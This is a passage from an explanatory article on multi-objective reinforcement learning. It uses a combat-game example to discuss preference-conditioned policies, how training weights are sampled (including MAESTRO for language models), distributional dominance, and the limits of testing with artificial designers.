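- With two objectives, even unlimited answers can't reveal which learned reward is which, or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of rewards predict exactly the same answers.

With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of correctly learned rewards is also Pareto-optimal under the expert's true rewards, though the method may miss part of the Pareto front. With three objectives, the guarantee for some of the policies is only approximate Pareto optimality.

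If a studio doesn't know which learned reward represents winning, it can't put winning first. It can avoid this problem by counting wins instead of learning that reward from comparisons. The method would be more useful for a style that nobody knows how to measure. Calling A and B "incomparable" adds little to the final choice, because the table already shows that neither dominates the other and the studio still has to pick one.

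### Postponing the choice

Another option is to train a single network that can play in many ways. This network, called a preference-conditioned policy, takes the weights on the objectives as an extra input. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws new weights, gives them to the network and rewards it according to those weights. Afterwards, the studio can adjust the weights and watch how the fighter's play changes.

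With weighted sums, this dial can have no effect over a wide range and then cause a sudden change. As the weight on winning falls from 0.98 to 0.42, a perfectly trained network would keep playing like B, then suddenly switch to C. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) instead use a smooth version of the Chebyshev function in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*. They prove that when the agent may randomise and all the weights are above zero, each setting has exactly one best vector return, which is Pareto-optimal. If the weights also stay above some fixed minimum, small changes in them cause only proportionally small changes in the return. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, not neural networks. On eight benchmark tasks, their neural-network version had the best average rank for hypervolume among the methods compared.

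The designer can also set the dial in words. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues train a robot controller that accepts either weights or phrases such as "run economically". The controller learns from recorded runs in three stages. The second stage is meant to use only high-quality data, so they keep only the runs in the first two layers from non-dominated sorting. The six fighters fill only two layers, so this filter would keep them all, including E.

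Training over all weights therefore also tends to treat the whole front equally. If the algorithm draws the weight on winning uniformly between 0 and 1, E is the best fighter for 27% of the draws, and that share of the training would teach the network to run away.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) studies how to choose the range of weights for language models. Its method, MAESTRO, writes the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model answered and added advice about licences if the weights were equal, but refused if all the weight was on harmlessness.

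They first tried drawing the weights from fixed Dirichlet distributions, which generate weights that sum to 1. Weights concentrated near the middle worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, those weights made the front collapse, while weights concentrated near the ends recovered it. The table shows what these choices would mean for the combat game.

| How the algorithm draws the weight on winning | Draws for which E is best |
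|---|---|
| Mostly near 0 and 1, Dirichlet (0.5, 0.5) | 35% |
| Uniformly from 0 to 1 | 27% |
| Mostly near the middle, Dirichlet (5, 5) | 7% |
| Uniformly from 0.5 to 1 | 0% |

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three fixed distributions, all of which treat the objectives symmetrically, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a designer favours one objective from the start, as in the last row.

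MAESTRO changes the distribution during training. It looks for the weights that the current model serves worst and trains more on those:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\ E_{\mathbf{w} \sim \text{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{J}(\theta, \mathbf{w})\big]$$

θ stands for the network's parameters, **α** sets the shape of the distribution, and **J** is the list of the model's expected rewards when given the weights **w**. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives. On one pair, it took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for training a separate model for each of eleven weightings.

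Training on the worst-served weights could hurt a studio that has a primary objective. Suppose the network already plays the best of the six fighters at every weight. Its weighted score is still lowest at a weight of 3/11 on winning, where C, D and E tie at 0.73. An algorithm that targeted the lowest scores would concentrate its training there, although the network has nothing left to learn and the studio would never choose that weight. (MAESTRO adjusts the distribution using the ranks of rewards within a batch, so it might settle on a different weight.) A low score can mean the network plays badly, or only that the trade-off is hard. Measuring how far the network falls short of the best achievable score would distinguish these cases, but that score is usually unknown.

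The studio can avoid most of these problems by limiting training to weights it might use. Including some weights outside that range would still be wise, because the Tennis results suggest that fighters nobody would ship can help the search. However the network is trained, someone eventually has to choose the weights. A preference-conditioned policy is most useful when the right weights vary, for instance if the game needs an aggressive guard on one level and an evasive one on the next.

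### Average matches and single matches

So far we have assumed that the studio cares about a fighter's averages, but a player who meets the fighter once cares about that one match. Hayes and colleagues pointed out that the utility of the average outcome can differ from the average utility of individual outcomes unless the utility function is linear.

Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, illustrate the difference with a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two. One treatment is equally likely to give (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its average is (0.5, 0.5). The other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The first treatment dominates on averages, but its utility is zero with either outcome. The second has a utility of 0.2025, so a patient who will be treated once should choose it.

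The same thing can happen with C and F. C dominates F, so until now the studio could always discard F. But suppose the two fighters distribute their distance as follows, and the studio values only stylish wins. The utility of a match is then the distance the fighter keeps if it wins, and zero if it loses.

| Fighter | Win rate | Distance in wins | Distance in losses | Average distance | Average utility |
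|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.80 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.500 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.525 |

C gets much of its distance from matches in which it runs away and loses. F keeps more distance when it wins, so it has the higher average utility. The Pareto front of expected returns leaves out the fighter this studio wants. (Adding 0.01 times the sum of the win result and the distance would make the utility strictly increasing without changing the order.)

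Röpke and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of outcomes. Let F_π(**v**) be the probability that a single run of policy π earns no more than **v** on every objective. Policy π distributionally dominates π′ if

$$F_{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) \le F_{\pi'}(\mathbf{v}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v}$$

and if, on at least one objective taken alone, π also has a strictly better distribution. C does not dominate F in this sense. For a win with a distance of 0.65, the probability of doing no better on either objective is 80% for C and only 25% for F. The set of policies that survive this comparison always contains the whole Pareto front and can be larger, so F would stay in.

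Even this larger set can omit the policy a designer wants. The guarantee covers designers whom Röpke and colleagues call multivariate risk-averse, meaning that having more of one objective never makes a gain on the other more valuable to them. The studio that wants stylish wins has the opposite preference, because it values distance only when the fighter wins. For example, one fighter might win half its matches at a distance of 0.90 and lose the rest at a distance of 0, while another wins half at a distance of 0 and loses the rest at a distance of 1. The second fighter distributionally dominates the first, but only the first produces stylish wins.

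*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) describes the Pareto front as capturing efficient trade-offs for certain decision-makers. In the combat game, the studio can fix the problem more directly by scoring each match when it ends and using "distance kept in matches won" as a separate objective. F then beats C on that objective, and ordinary Pareto dominance keeps both.

This distinction also affects how to ask the designer questions. A designer who looks at a table compares averages, while one who watches recordings compares single matches, as the expert does in Drago and colleagues' method. These comparisons can lead to different fighters, so the studio should ask for the one that matches what it cares about.

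### Artificial designers

No person chose a policy in the tests of Zeng's method or IPRO. Zeng used an artificial user whose choices followed a formula. Röpke and colleagues generated random increasing functions to measure how much utility a designer might lose by choosing from an incomplete front. Such tests can show that an algorithm finds a policy that a given formula ranks highly, but not that designers have such a formula or answer consistently enough for an algorithm to learn it.

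Unlike a formula, a designer may rank A and B differently depending on how they are presented. "One more loss in a hundred" may sound trivial next to 0.50 of distance, but a designer who has just watched B lose might feel differently. Adding E to the list might also make B's distance look small, much as adding E moves the ideal point in the Chebyshev rule. These tests don't measure how large such effects are, so a method that needs only two correct answers from an artificial designer may need many more from a real one.

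Decision-support tools could make the choice easier without making it for the designer. A tool for the studio might first remove fighters below the studio's minimum win rate and group those that play almost identically. For each remaining fighter, it could show recordings of wins and losses separately, along with what the studio would gain and lose by moving to the next fighter on the front. Researchers could test whether this helps by showing several designers the same fighters as a table, a plot and recordings, and checking whether each designer picks the same one every time.
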